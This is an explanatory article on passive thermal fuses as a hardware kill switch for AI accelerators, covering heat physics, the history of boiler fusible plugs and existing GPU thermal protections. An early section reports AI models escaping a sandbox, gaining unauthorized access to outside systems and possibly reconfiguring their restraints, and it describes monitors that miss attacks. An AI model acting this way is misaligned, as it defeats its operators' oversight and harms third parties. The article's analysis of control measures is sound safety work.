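# Passive thermal fuses as a fail-safe for AI accelerators

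## The question and the physics behind it

A thermal fuse is a small component that permanently opens an electrical circuit when it reaches a set temperature. In one common design, a solid pellet holds a spring-loaded contact closed. When the pellet melts, the spring opens the contact and the current stops. Hair dryers and coffee makers contain such fuses as a last protection against fire. Steam boilers used the same idea before homes had electricity. They had a fusible plug, a piece of metal with a low melting point, in the boiler wall that melted when the water ran short. Neither device needs software, a powered sensor or a person watching.

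An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the arithmetic of training and running AI models, together with the board that carries and powers it. Accelerators turn a great deal of electricity into heat, so a thermal fuse, a part that melts or springs open at a set temperature, seems a natural way to disable one even if all the software on the machine were faulty, compromised or uncooperative. Whether this would work depends partly on physics and partly on why someone wants to turn the accelerator off, which can be for any of several unrelated reasons.

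### Why anyone wants a switch with no software in it

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, raised the underlying worry in a September 2025 keynote in Santa Clara, which Timothy Prickett Morgan reported in The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. Ho said that most safety work happens in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware." He called models "really devious" and said that, as a hardware engineer, he wanted to make sure the plug could be pulled, though he did not say that it had stopped working.

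Ho proposed kill switches in the fabric that coordinates a cluster of machines, circuits in the silicon that monitor for abnormal patterns of computation and memory use, and secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor. All three are powered electronics that contain logic. Ho was asking for safety in hardware, which is a looser requirement than asking for a switch that works without software.

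The worry has since become more concrete. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI models under test escaped a sandbox, an enclosure with limited internet access, through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, though a vendor had wrongly left the internet connection open in those tests. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems.

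That ability now depends mostly on software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which an AI monitor reads the model's written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitor missed the same 20 attacks in every trial and caught only eight attacks every time.

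Axios also points out that there is no single plug to pull, because a strong AI system runs across many machines at once. This is a particular problem for thermal fuses, because each fuse disables only its own board, and a system spread over thousands of boards would lose just one.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) argues that restraints on AI should sit in circuits that no software can reach. An AI agent is useful only if it has broad permissions on its host computer. With those permissions, it runs alongside the programs meant to restrain it and may be able to reconfigure them.

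Ma and Forzani would rather slow the chip by restricting its cache and memory traffic than shut it off completely. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, cutting one such resource to an eighth removed up to 80% of performance. A full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. A thermal fuse would cause the full shutdown they want to avoid, and nobody can reset it.

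### From electricity to heat

In AMD's MI355X platform, for example, eight accelerator modules sit on one large circuit board, each with a GPU and 288 GB of memory. AMD rates each module at up to 1,400 W; a domestic fan heater draws about 2,000 W. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 W per GPU for the performance comparisons in its June 2026 datasheet for the Vera Rubin generation. Tom's Hardware gives an unofficial figure of 2,300 W in *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

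A processor is almost literally a heater. Nearly all the electrical energy that computing equipment consumes ends up as heat, according to ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation. A processor does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or drains a tiny capacitance, and the current heats the metal and silicon it passes through. Current also leaks through transistors that are nominally off, which produces more heat. The results leave the chip as electrical or optical signals, which carry a negligible share of the energy. For practical purposes, a chip that draws 1,000 W is a 1,000 W heat source, whatever it is calculating.

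A cooling system has to carry that heat away continuously. Air cooling has reached its practical limits in dense installations, according to ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, and the dominant method for AI is now the cold plate. Demetriou and Quirk (2025) describe this as a heat exchanger, a metal plate on the processor with liquid running through it. Heat passes from the transistors through the silicon, across a thin layer of soft conductive material, into the metal and then into the liquid, which takes it out of the server.

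AMD supplies the MI355X with bare chips, and the server makers fit the cold plates. AMD recommends a flow of 2.1 litres a minute for each module, and the water-glycol coolant may enter at up to 43 °C. At that flow and 1,400 W, the coolant warms by about 10 °C as it passes through the plate.

Two definitions are enough to turn this into a formula. The junction temperature is the temperature of the working transistors inside the chip. Thermal resistance is the temperature rise per watt between two points on the path that heat takes out of the chip, here from the coolant inlet to the transistors. Then:

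junction temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

If a chip draws 1,000 W, its coolant is at 40 °C and the thermal resistance between the junction and the coolant is 0.045 °C per watt, the junction is 1,000 × 0.045 = 45 °C hotter than the coolant, or 85 °C. These values are illustrative and don't come from any maker's specification.

Suppose the junction reaches 105 °C instead. The cooling plant may have failed, so that the coolant arrives at 60 °C. The cold plate may have come slightly loose, raising the thermal resistance to 0.065 °C per watt. Or the cooling may be working normally while the chip draws about 1,440 W. A part that responds only to temperature would respond the same way in all three cases. Temperature can also fall without any change in the work. With coolant at 20 °C, the original 1,000 W workload runs at 65 °C. No term in the formula depends on who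 owns the chip or what program it is running.

As chip power rises, the cooling path needs a lower thermal resistance, and small defects in it cause larger temperature increases. NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin racks for water that enters at 45 °C. To hold a junction at 85 °C with water that warm, an 1,800 W chip needs a thermal resistance of about 0.022 °C per watt, half the value in the worked example. A 2,300 W chip needs about 0.017. If a badly seated plate adds 0.01 °C per watt, it raises the junction temperature by 10 °C at 1,000 W and 23 °C at 2,300 W.

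The formula describes a steady state, in which heat leaves as fast as it arrives. If the pump stops, heat builds up in the chip and the plate, and the temperature climbs until something reduces the power. As a rough guide, 1,000 W warms half a kilogram of copper by about 5 °C every second. Any protection against a stopped pump therefore has only seconds to work, and a fuse needs some of that time to reach its melting point.

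### Trigger and actuator, passive and active

Every safety switch has a trigger, which determines when to act, and an actuator, which carries out the action. A thermal fuse combines them in one small can, with a melting pellet as the trigger and a spring and contacts as the actuator. Most designs for an AI kill switch separate them. Ma and Forzani treat detection and enforcement as separate problems and work only on enforcement. Their throttling circuits could be triggered by a classifier on the chip or by a cryptographically signed message from an outside authority, provided that the path to the circuits is as well protected as the circuits themselves. If the command comes from a server, the switch is no more trustworthy than that server, even if its contacts open flawlessly.

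*Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines a safety device as passive if it contains everything it needs to move from its normal state to its safe state: something to initiate the change, a force to carry it out, and a means of staying in the new state. A device that needs any of these from outside is active. A thermal fuse is passive by this definition because heat initiates the change, a compressed spring supplies the force, and the melted pellet does not re-form.

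The IAEA account also grades passivity. In the strictest grade nothing moves, as with the metal cladding around nuclear fuel. A lower grade allows moving mechanical parts and includes spring-loaded relief valves and some temperature-operated trips. A spring-loaded thermal fuse belongs in this grade. The lowest grade is called "passive execution/active initiation" and includes control rods that fall into a reactor under gravity once a logic circuit releases them. An accelerator with a spring-loaded breaker that opened on receipt of a signed message would fit roughly in this grade, because the actuator is passive but the trigger is active. The IAEA's 2022 glossary is stricter and says that a passive component has no moving part, but it makes an exception for very reliable components that work by irreversible change. A plain slug of melting alloy fits that description better than a spring does.

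Being passive does not make a device dependable. The 1991 document warns that passive devices are still subject to mechanical failure and deliberate interference. It defines fail-safe to mean that a particular kind of failure leads directly to a safe condition, so the term applies only when that kind of failure is stated. For example, a thermal fuse is fail-safe against a broken lead, because the power goes off if vibration snaps the lead. It is not fail-safe against welded contacts, which keep the power on however hot the board becomes.

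A safeguard built in hardware can still depend on software, as the electronic fuse shows. Electronic Design's *Electronic Fuses* (2025) describes one that Texas Instruments makes for AI servers. A single package holds a power transistor that can cut the supply, a current sensor, a digital controller and a timer. The timer keeps the fuse from tripping needlessly when AI chips draw sudden large surges of current, and the user can program how long a surge may last. The device therefore needs power, and anyone who can change the setting can change when it trips. The throttling circuits that Ma and Forzani propose have no interface visible to software, but they still need power and an incoming signal, while a thermal fuse needs neither.

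### Four hazards

A hazard is the harmful condition that a safety device is meant to guard against, and it is not the same thing as the quantity the device senses. A thermal fuse senses temperature and nothing else. Four quite different hazards lie behind the demand for an off-switch:

- **A cooling or electrical fault:** a stopped pump, a leak, a loose cold plate or a short circuit overheats the accelerator and threatens to damage it or start a fire.
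- **Stolen or smuggled chips:** accelerators reach someone whom the owner or the law bars from having them, and work there as well as anywhere else.
- **Computation that breaks a rule or agreement:** a lawful holder uses accelerators for something forbidden, such as a training run larger than a treaty allows.
- **An AI system acting against its operators:** a model running on the accelerators does things its operators did not intend and would stop if they could, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

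The hazards also differ in who would want the fuse to fail. Nobody would in a cooling fault, but the other hazards involve someone or something that might try to defeat it. A smuggler can work on the board at a bench, with tools and plenty of time. An operator who breaks an agreement controls the building, including the coolant temperature, which is one of the terms in the formula. An AI system can't physically tamper with the fuse, but it may have access to the software that schedules work and runs the pumps.

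Ma and Forzani observe that proposals for governing chips through hardware mostly address threats from unauthorized people, not from a model that is already authorized to be inside the system. Their own design accounts for both, including a person with physical access, but it assumes that neither can alter circuits etched into the chip. A thermal fuse soldered to the board is outside the chip, so a person with a soldering iron can reach it.

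## The fusible plug: how it works and why it sometimes failed

The fusible plug has been in use much longer than the thermal fuse, and several government studies have examined why plugs failed. Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer and champion of high-pressure steam, invented it in 1803 after one of his new boilers exploded. His opponents blamed high-pressure steam, but Trevithick showed that the man tending the fire had let the boiler run short of water. He then publicised the plug widely and did not patent it. The United States required plugs in all its merchant steamships from 1852.

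### From low water to escaping steam

The fire in a locomotive boiler burns inside a metal firebox, with water around its sides and over its roof, or crown. The gases beneath the crown can reach 540 °C or more, hot enough to soften the copper used in many fireboxes. Yet the crown normally stays close to the temperature of the water above it, because the boiling water removes heat as fast as the fire supplies it. The boiler pressure sets the water's temperature. In *An Investigation of Fusible Tin Boiler Plugs*, a study for the US Bureau of Standards, Burgess and Merica (1915) give it as about 180 °C at 150 pounds per square inch (psi).

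The plug is a threaded bronze cylinder, typically about an inch across, with a tapered, tin-filled hole through it. The narrow end faces the fire, so the boiler pressure wedges the tin in place. The plug screws into the crown and stands about an inch above it in the water.

If the crew feeds in too little water, the level drops until the top of the plug is exposed while the crown still has a little water over it. Steam carries heat away far less well than boiling water does. In the formula for a chip's temperature, this would be a sudden rise in thermal resistance with the power unchanged. The tin heats to its melting point, 231.9 °C, the pressure blows it out, and steam rushes through the hole into the firebox. If the crew hears the steam and understands what it means, they have some time before the crown overheats.

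Without that warning, the crown may get so hot that it can no longer hold the pressure. It then tears open and throws the fire into the cab. The water left in the boiler is far above 100 °C, so it flashes into steam as soon as the pressure drops.

The melting point must be within a fairly narrow range. If it is too close to the temperature of the water, the plug melts in normal running. Tin melts about 50 °C above the water temperature at 150 psi, but only about 24 °C above it at 250 psi. 250 psi is the limit for fusible plugs in several of the old textbooks that Bruce Babcock, a steam enthusiast, surveyed for the magazine Farm Collector. If the melting point is too high, the crown weakens before the plug melts. Some manuals included instructions to refill a melted plug with babbitt, a bearing alloy that melts at 343 to 385 °C. Babcock calculated from an engineering handbook that structural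 steel loses 18 to 30 percent of its strength between the melting point of tin and those temperatures.

### Four conditions

The plug worked without instruments because it met four separate conditions:

1. The hazard itself causes the sensed quantity. Loss of water is what makes the plug hot.
2. The same heat supplies the energy to act. It melts the tin, and the steam pressure that makes low water so dangerous pushes the molten metal out.
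3. No signal path exists that anyone could cut or spoof. One piece of metal senses the temperature and opens the hole.
4. The crew cannot hold the temperature down while the hazard continues. To cool the plug they must cover it with water or take away the fire, and either of these ends the danger.

A float wired to an electric bell would meet only the first of these conditions. Low water makes the float sink, but the bell needs a battery, the wire can break, and a crew tired of the noise can tie the float up while the boiler runs dry.

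Low water reliably heats the plug, but the plug can also overheat when the boiler is full. Frederick Hutton warned in his 1903 textbook, which Babcock quotes, that a crust of boiler scale, the mineral deposit left by hard water, can keep the water from cooling the plug, which then melts. With AI accelerators, a hazard may also produce no extra heat at all. For example, a stolen accelerator runs no hotter than a bought one.

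The conditions also assume that the plug is still there, and someone could replace it without understanding the boiler's physics. Babcock wrote in another article for Farm Collector that when he unscrewed the plug from a portable steam engine built around 1899, he found it was an ordinary cast-iron pipe plug. Cast iron melts at about 1,200 °C. A boiler-room manual of 1903 recommended driving a piece of pine into the hole if low water melted the plug when work had to go on.

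### An alarm that needed a crew

The plug warned the crew, who then had to make the boiler safe themselves. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Boiler incident on the Kirklees Light Railway* (2012), an official British accident report, describes the plug as a warning that does not prevent overheating. The crew has to "drop the fire", by tipping or raking the burning coal out of the firebox. The trigger was therefore passive, but removing the hazard took human action. A thermal fuse in a hair dryer, by contrast, cuts off the source of the heat itself.

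On 3 July 2011 a small locomotive was hauling 25 to 30 passengers up a tourist line near Huddersfield. The driver was on his second shift since qualifying on steam. When the water fell to the bottom of the gauge glass, which shows the boiler's water level, he stopped and telephoned the officer in charge of the railway. During the call he put more coal on the fire. Witnesses remembered a high-pitched whistling, which the investigators think was probably the plug. The crew dropped the fire only after the officer reached them on another locomotive and saw paint blistering off the boiler. The crown was badly damaged but held, and nobody was hurt.

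The plug had worked, but the driver did not know how to respond. The railway had no procedure for boiler emergencies and no written syllabus for training drivers. The investigators also thought the plug might have been leaking before it melted, which would have helped to lower the water level.

In almost all the other recent British cases of a melted plug, according to the Branch, the crew noticed and promptly dropped the fire. The exception was on the East Lancashire Railway in May 2009, when one of a locomotive's plugs melted after trouble with the injectors, which force water into the boiler. The crew got the injectors working again and finished the journey, and nobody noticed the melted plug until the engine was back in its shed that evening.

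For much of the nineteenth century, engineers also disagreed about how to respond to an overheated crown. Experiments at the Franklin Institute in the 1830s suggested that cold water would turn to steam so fast that the boiler would burst. Investigators of explosions in 1852 and 1907 rejected this, and the 1907 inquiry cited tests in which adding cold water made the pressure fall. Later firemen learned to add water and get rid of the fire. In johnofwessex's *Boilers & Accidents* (2016), a thread on a British railway-preservation forum, one former fireman recalls that his instructions included demolishing the brick arch inside the firebox, though nobody told him how.

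Sources disagree about whether the escaping steam helps by itself. According to a 1926 manual in Babcock's survey, a hole of half or three-quarters of an inch would probably not let out steam fast enough to prevent excess pressure, but a large escape of steam and water could partly put out the fire. A member of the forum argues that it could not, because water at boiler pressure flashes into steam as it enters the firebox, and steam will not damp a coal fire. He adds that the hole is tiny compared with the main steam pipe. Another member accepts that a plug might have put out the small fires of the 1820s, but not a big, deep one.

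Boiler size probably explains much of the disagreement. By the usual formula for steam escaping through an orifice, a half-inch hole at 150 psi passes at most about 750 kg an hour. A large express locomotive can make more than ten tonnes an hour, so the loss would barely affect its boiler, while a 45-horsepower farm engine might make only about as much steam as the hole lets out. On the small Kirklees locomotive, the pressure had fallen from its normal 160–170 psi to around 100 psi by the time the crew dropped the fire, but the crown still overheated.

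### Solid plugs, cored plugs and the *Princess Alexandra*

The plain solid plug was also often too quiet to serve as an alarm. Its tin tends to melt first along a narrow channel, and water spurts through. Even high-pressure boiler water is cooler than melting tin, so the jet can freeze the remaining metal in place. The crew then hears only a thin hiss of steam, which is easy to miss. Burgess and Merica found two used plugs with the tin half blown out and apparently set solid again by an inrush of cooler water.

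Makers introduced the cored plug in the 1860s to solve this problem. A layer of low-melting alloy solders its solid brass or bronze centre into the casing. Nothing escapes until the alloy has softened enough to release the centre, which then shoots out and opens the whole bore at once.

Improved plugs were slow to reach some engines. After a fatal explosion at Honeybourne in England during the Second World War, the inspecting officer recommended an improved plug in January 1944. According to *locomotive boiler explosions* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the ministry ordered the new plugs immediately but had not received enough of them by the end of August. That month, another explosion fatally injured the driver and fireman of an engine that still lacked the new plug.

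A fully melted plug could also go unrecognised. On 7 March 1948 the express locomotive *Princess Alexandra* was hauling a passenger train from Glasgow to London. One or more of its fusible plugs had melted earlier that day. According to an account on the preservation forum, the crew noticed something blowing in the firebox and stopped at Carstairs to have a fitter look at it, but he could find nothing wrong above the large, fierce fire. The two gauge glasses disagreed, and the crew had shut off the one that was reading correctly, so they believed they had plenty of water. The crown collapsed about five miles further on. Hansard (1948) records that the driver was killed and the fireman seriously injured. The later inquiry found both gauges defective.

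Forum members explain why the fitter might have missed it. Steam is invisible until it condenses, and the draught through a working firebox pulls it away from the cab towards the boiler tubes. A melted plug is also hard to tell from a leaking tube by ear. The account gives a guess of 10 to 15 minutes between the melting of the plugs and the collapse, which would have been enough time to save the engine. The crew trusted the gauge, and the blow in the firebox had several harmless explanations.

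### The *Jefferson* plug and the Bureau of Standards

On 11 May 1914 a boiler exploded on the American steamship *Jefferson* and killed several people. The investigators blamed low water. The plug should have melted, but it was still in place and looked sound. At the Bureau of Standards, Burgess and Merica sawed it in half and found a greenish-white mass that was mostly tin oxide, with only traces of tin. The oxide melts above 1,600 °C, so the bronze casing and even the steel of the boiler would have melted first.

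To find out how common this was, they asked the Steamboat Inspection Service, the federal agency that inspected ships' boilers, for more plugs. The Service sent 1,050, made by 105 firms. About 950 were new, and about 100 had spent four to twelve months in a boiler. The two physicists measured the plugs, sawed them open, and tested the purity of the tin in some of them by melting point and chemical analysis.

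None of the new plugs contained oxide. Among the used ones, 22 seemed unchanged and 47 had lost some tin at the fire end but were otherwise sound. Others had swollen, corroded or begun to blow out. Seven were so blocked by oxide or other crust that they would probably have held the boiler pressure even after their remaining tin had melted. Burgess and Merica called these seven dangerous. Inspectors had happened to remove the used plugs, so seven in a hundred is only a rough estimate of the failure rate at sea. But the Service was responsible for about 11,850 boilers that needed plugs, and even a one percent failure rate would have left more than a hundred plugs that would not work.

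The *Jefferson* plug and four of the used plugs had the same defect, a network of oxide running through the tin from the water end. All five came from one manufacturer, whose tin contained zinc but no lead. Burgess and Merica worked out how the network formed. Solid tin dissolves very little zinc, probably less than 0.2 percent, so the rest separates out as the plug cools. Over months at boiler temperature, this zinc collects in thin envelopes around the tin crystals. Boiler water corrodes zinc more readily than tin, so the corrosion follows these envelopes into the plug. The tin then oxidises outwards from the corroded channels, leaving a rigid network of oxide.

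Burgess and Merica tested the explanation by making plugs with known amounts of zinc and lead and heating them in water at 180 to 195 °C for about 500 hours. Every plug with zinc and no lead developed the network structure. Two high-grade commercial tins, Banka and Straits, showed only slight surface oxidation. In plugs that contained both impurities, lead inhibited the network, which explains why other makers' impure plugs had often survived. They still advised against adding lead as a remedy, because lead can form a network of its own. They recommended using tin as free as possible from both metals.

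Another kind of crust formed at the fire end, where sulphurous gases from the coal attacked the tin. But one plug had a crust that was about 96 percent calcium sulphate, and Burgess and Merica inferred that someone had packed it with plaster of Paris to stop a leak. Leaks were common because tin and bronze expand by different amounts as they heat. People noticed a leaking plug because it was a nuisance, so in that respect the plug was fail-safe, but plastering over the leak meant the plug might never open.

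The Inspection Service had required Banka tin, which is naturally very pure, since 1888, and by 1914 manufacturers had to swear that they used it. Yet of about 70 plugs whose melting point the Bureau measured, only 11 came within half a degree of pure tin's melting point. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which wrote the standard boiler code, asked only for tin that melted between 400 and 500 °F (204 and 260 °C). Tin with 65 percent lead would have met this specification, which Burgess and Merica called "worthless".

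Within about six weeks of the explosion, before the full results were in, the Service ordered makers to refill all their unsold plugs and submit one sample from every 20. Ship operators had to replace plugs after four months of service, and boilers that had needed one plug now needed at least two. In 1915 the Service proposed to extend the replacement interval to six months and to require tin at least 99.7 percent pure, with no more than 0.1 percent each of lead and zinc.

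Manufacturing improved slowly. *Tin Fusible Boiler-Plug Manufacture And Testing* (Gurevich, 1919) reports tests of some 1,500 plugs from about 100 makers. Several makers now produced good plugs with every pouring, but others still did not. Babcock's chronology of the plug in *Farm Collector* summarises another Bureau study, from 1920, of unused plugs. Some had loose fillings or brass casings, which contain zinc. In other cases the maker had started with impure tin, overheated the metal, or melted good tin in a pot dirty with lead or zinc.

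In August 1925 a boiler explosion on the excursion steamer *Mackinac* in Rhode Island killed 55 people, according to US Deadly Events' *1925 — Aug 18, Steamer Mackinac Boiler Explosion, Narragansett Bay, RI*. The explosion led the Bureau to examine plugs in service again, and Freeman, Scherrer and Rosenberg reported the results in *Reliability of fusible tin boiler plugs in service* (1930). According to Babcock's summary, they concluded that 10 percent of the plugs then in use could not be expected to work, although all had been in place for less than a year and a half. The main cause this time was boiler water seeping between the tin and the casing. The 1915 and 1930 samples are not strictly comparable, but fifteen years of purer tin had clearly not solved the problem. The authorities added a test for loose fillings.

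### Ageing that nobody could see

Most parts of a steam engine show their faults while the engine runs. A worn bearing knocks, and a bad injector stops feeding water. A fusible plug acts only when the water runs low, so until then the crew has no reason to suspect that it is full of oxide.

Babcock notes that even the Bureau's researchers could not always tell good plugs from bad by inspection before testing them in the laboratory. When he took an old plug from his 1911 traction engine to a metallurgist, the metallurgist proposed to analyse the contents and look up the melting point in a handbook instead of melting them. Babcock insisted on the melting test, and the filling, a mixture of lead and tin, did not melt even above 1,000 °F (538 °C). The analysis had identified the elements correctly, but it could not distinguish a metal from its oxide. A second old plug behaved the same way, while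 the tin in one that had served for only 18 months ran out almost as soon as he put a torch to it. Four or five plugs from hobbyists' engines are weak evidence of how many fail, but they show that an old plug can be useless and still have a metallic shine.

The only sure way to test a plug is to melt it, which destroys it, so engineers replaced plugs on a schedule. ASME added yearly replacement to its code in 1918 or 1924, in an appendix that was not binding on its own. If plugs go bad at a steady rate *r* per year and the owner replaces them every *T* years, the average chance that a plug is bad when needed is about *rT*/2. With 10 percent going bad each year, yearly replacement leaves an average of 5 percent bad, and replacement every four months leaves under 2 percent. Corrosion probably doesn't work at a steady rate, and if it starts slowly, early replacement leaves even fewer bad plugs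 than this estimate.

Plugs need replacing as well as cleaning, because cleaning removes the scale on the end of a plug but leaves any oxide inside it. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Fusible plugs* (1999) requires railways that use plugs in steam locomotives to remove them and clean off the scale at least every 31 service days. According to Babcock, the US Coast Guard decided in 2002 that a ship's plugs could stay in service as long as an inspector thought they looked satisfactory.

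Some people thought boilers were better off without plugs. Burgess and Merica report that the US Navy did not use them because it believed they encouraged negligence. James Maggard, who wrote a manual for traction-engine drivers, said he would have no objection to the plug "if the engineer did not know it was there." The argument is strongest against a plug that no longer works, since a crew that trusts it and lets the water run lower has less protection than a crew with no plug.

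After the *Jefferson* explosion, the Service required two plugs, which greatly reduces the risk if they fail independently. With yearly replacement and the 10 percent rate, the chance that both have failed averages about one in 300. But two plugs poured from the same impure batch of tin are likely to fail together. The five plugs with the oxide network came from one maker and had the same impurity. Thermal fuses from a single production batch, soldered to thousands of accelerators, could also share a defect, and an electrical check would show only that each fuse still conducts.

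## The thermal protection accelerators already have

Accelerators already have several layers of electronic thermal protection. As the chip warms, the first layers throttle it, which means lowering its clock speed or power to keep its temperature or power draw within limits. If the chip keeps getting hotter, later layers shut it down. Many of these layers run on firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that runs its controllers. Firmware can keep working after the server's operating system has crashed.

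The C600, an accelerator card from the British chip company Graphcore, has both kinds of layer. Graphcore's *Thermal protection* lists four steps, which all depend on temperature sensing inside the accelerator chip:

| Chip temperature | What acts | What it does | When the chip recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 °C | Firmware | Caps power at 132 W | At 76 °C |
| 85 °C | Firmware | Slows the clock to 200 MHz | At 80 °C |
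| 92 °C | Firmware | Removes the chip's power | Not by cooling alone |
| 97 °C | Direct hardware control | Puts the chip into reset | Not by cooling alone |

The first two steps might occur if the incoming air is too warm or the airflow is poor, and the card keeps working through them. Each recovery temperature is a few degrees below its trigger temperature, so the card doesn't switch rapidly back and forth between full and reduced speed. The last two steps should happen only when the card has a fault, and they end whatever application is running.

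If the firmware removes the power at 92 °C, the chip should never reach 97 °C. The reset at 97 °C therefore protects mainly against firmware failure, but it is weaker than removing the power. A chip in reset does no computing, so its transistors almost stop switching, but the supply stays connected and current still leaks through. If the fault is a short circuit inside the chip, a reset may not stop the heating.

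### Throttling by software and by hardware

NVIDIA's H100 has separate software and hardware throttling. For the version that plugs into an ordinary server slot, a fanless 350 W card, NVIDIA (2022) specifies the thresholds relative to a temperature limit. Software starts to lower the clock at the limit, hardware halves the clock at 2 °C above it, and hardware shuts the GPU down at 5 °C above it. An older readout for an unnamed GPU, which a user posted in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, lists the corresponding thresholds as 88, 92 and 95 °C.

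Software and hardware throttling are both temporary. The software trims the clock speed while the chip is above its maximum operating temperature, according to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its command-line tool for managing GPUs. The hardware cuts the clock speed by a factor of two or more in a single step. It can also make this cut in response to a power brake, an outside signal that the server's power supply can send.

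The software layer is easier to change. On GPUs that support it, anyone with administrator rights can set the temperature the GPU tries to hold under load, within limits fixed for that model. They can also set the power limit, from 200 to 350 W on the H100 card. The tool for changing these settings also displays the temperatures for hardware slowdown and shutdown, but has no option to change them.

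On the H100, the displayed margin depends on the temperatures of both the GPU and its memory, but only the GPU's own highest temperature can trigger the shutdown. NVIDIA warns that the margin can therefore fall below the shutdown threshold while the GPU is still running.

Halving the clock roughly halves the heat that comes from switching. That can make up for a doubling of thermal resistance, but not a tripling. With throttling, a heavily loaded chip with mediocre cooling also usually slows down long before it gets hot enough to shut down.

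If the cooling stops completely, throttling only delays the shutdown. Suppose the server's fans fail and the H100's heat goes into half a kilogram of copper. At 175 W, half the card's normal maximum, the copper warms by about 0.9 °C per second. The shutdown threshold is 3 °C above the hardware slowdown threshold, so the card would shut down a little over three seconds after the slowdown starts.

### Shutdown by firmware and by hardware

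AMD's Alveo U55C is an accelerator card built around a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. AMD's *Alveo U55C Data Center Accelerator Cards Data Sheet* (2023) describes always-on shutdown logic that the user cannot disable. The logic cuts power to the FPGA at 107 °C. The card then disappears from the server's list of connected devices and returns only after someone turns the server fully off and on again.

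The temperature reading comes from a satellite controller, a small separate processor on the card that stays powered during the shutdown. *Appendix A*, a reference page from Alveo's designer, Xilinx (later bought by AMD), says the controller's firmware cuts the power. The user has no setting to turn this protection off, but it still fails if the firmware hangs or misreads the sensor.

The regulator that supplies the U55C's FPGA core also monitors its own temperature and current, and the card shuts down if the regulator reaches 125 °C or the current reaches 180 A. Without the auxiliary power cables, the current limit is 60 A. A short circuit could trip the current limit before the FPGA got hot.

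Other Alveo cards arrange the layers differently. The U280 throttles its clock at 92 °C and stops it completely at 97 °C, according to AMD's *U280 Gen3x16 XDMA base_1 Platform*, and Xilinx lists 107 °C as the temperature at which the firmware removes power. The U30 has a temperature-sensor chip with limits permanently programmed at the factory. This chip can shut down the processors itself when they pass 100 °C or the board passes 85 °C. That leaves less for the firmware to do, although the satellite controller also configures the sensor chip each time the card starts.

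NVIDIA treats temperatures up to 99 °C as normal for its Spectrum-6, a chip for the network switches that connect servers, and warns that performance may degrade from 100 °C. Firmware shuts the chip down between 110 and 119 °C, and hardware does so from 120 °C. This gives the firmware a 10 °C margin to act first, compared with 5 °C on the C600. A wider margin makes an unnecessary hardware shutdown less likely, but it also lets the chip get hotter if the firmware has failed.

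### The memory and the power supply

Most large AI accelerators keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. The memory has an emergency signal called CATTRIP, short for catastrophic trip. Intel's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM2) Interface FPGA IP User Guide* (2024) describes how it works on one of Intel's FPGAs. A sensor detects whether any chip in the stack has exceeded a temperature limit, which the memory's maker sets below the point of permanent damage. If one has, the stack switches an output pin from 0 to 1, and the memory controller stops all traffic to the stack indefinitely. To clear the signal, someone must cut the power and let the device cool.

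Before that point, the controller can throttle the memory by accepting fewer commands, starting at a temperature the designer chooses. The memory also signals to the controller how often its contents need refreshing, because the stored charge leaks faster when the chips are hot.

CATTRIP is only a signal, and the system around the memory has to cut the power. In the network chips covered by Broadcom's *StrataDNX HBM Configuration and Debugging Guide* (2021), the signal triggers a function in the customer's software that turns off the memory's power supplies. The chip also raises an alarm on a separate pin. If the software has crashed, the memory loses power only if the customer has connected that pin to something else that can cut it. Intel's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM2E) Interface Agilex™ 7 M-Series FPGA IP User Guide*, which covers a later generation of memory, advises designers to monitor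 the signal directly because CATTRIP is too critical to leave to a program that checks a register periodically.

Electronic fuses, the transistor switches that can cut a board's supply, also protect themselves from overheating. The parts described in Texas Instruments' *Thermal Shutdown* (2022) shut off at a junction temperature of typically 154 °C. A circuit near the power transistor converts the transistor's temperature into a voltage or current and compares that with a fixed reference. After shutting off, some electronic fuses stay off until someone cycles the power, while others turn back on automatically once they have cooled.

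This shutdown depends on the temperature of the electronic fuse's own junction, so it does little to protect the accelerator. If a loose cold plate lets an accelerator reach 120 °C while it draws a normal current, the electronic fuse may still be well below 154 °C.

### Independent of the operating system, but not passive

Many of these protections would keep working if the operating system crashed or an AI system took control of it, so they already provide part of what people want from a switch with no software. But none of the layers is passive. Although they respond to heat produced by the fault itself, as the fusible plug does, they need a power supply to act, and their signals pass through circuits that can break.

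A complete loss of power is harmless, because the accelerator stops too. The danger is that the controller fails while the accelerator still has power. Whether the accelerator then shuts off depends on the wiring. If the power regulator runs only while the controller holds an "enable" line on, the accelerator turns off when the controller loses power. If the controller has to send an "off" signal instead, the accelerator stays on when the controller fails. Even with an enable line, the accelerator can stay on if the controller freezes with the line still on.

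CATTRIP has a similar weakness. The pin outputs 1 when the memory is dangerously hot and 0 otherwise, so if the connection breaks, the receiving circuit will probably read 0, as it would for cool memory, unless the designer has added a check for this. A broken lead on a thermal fuse cuts the power instead.

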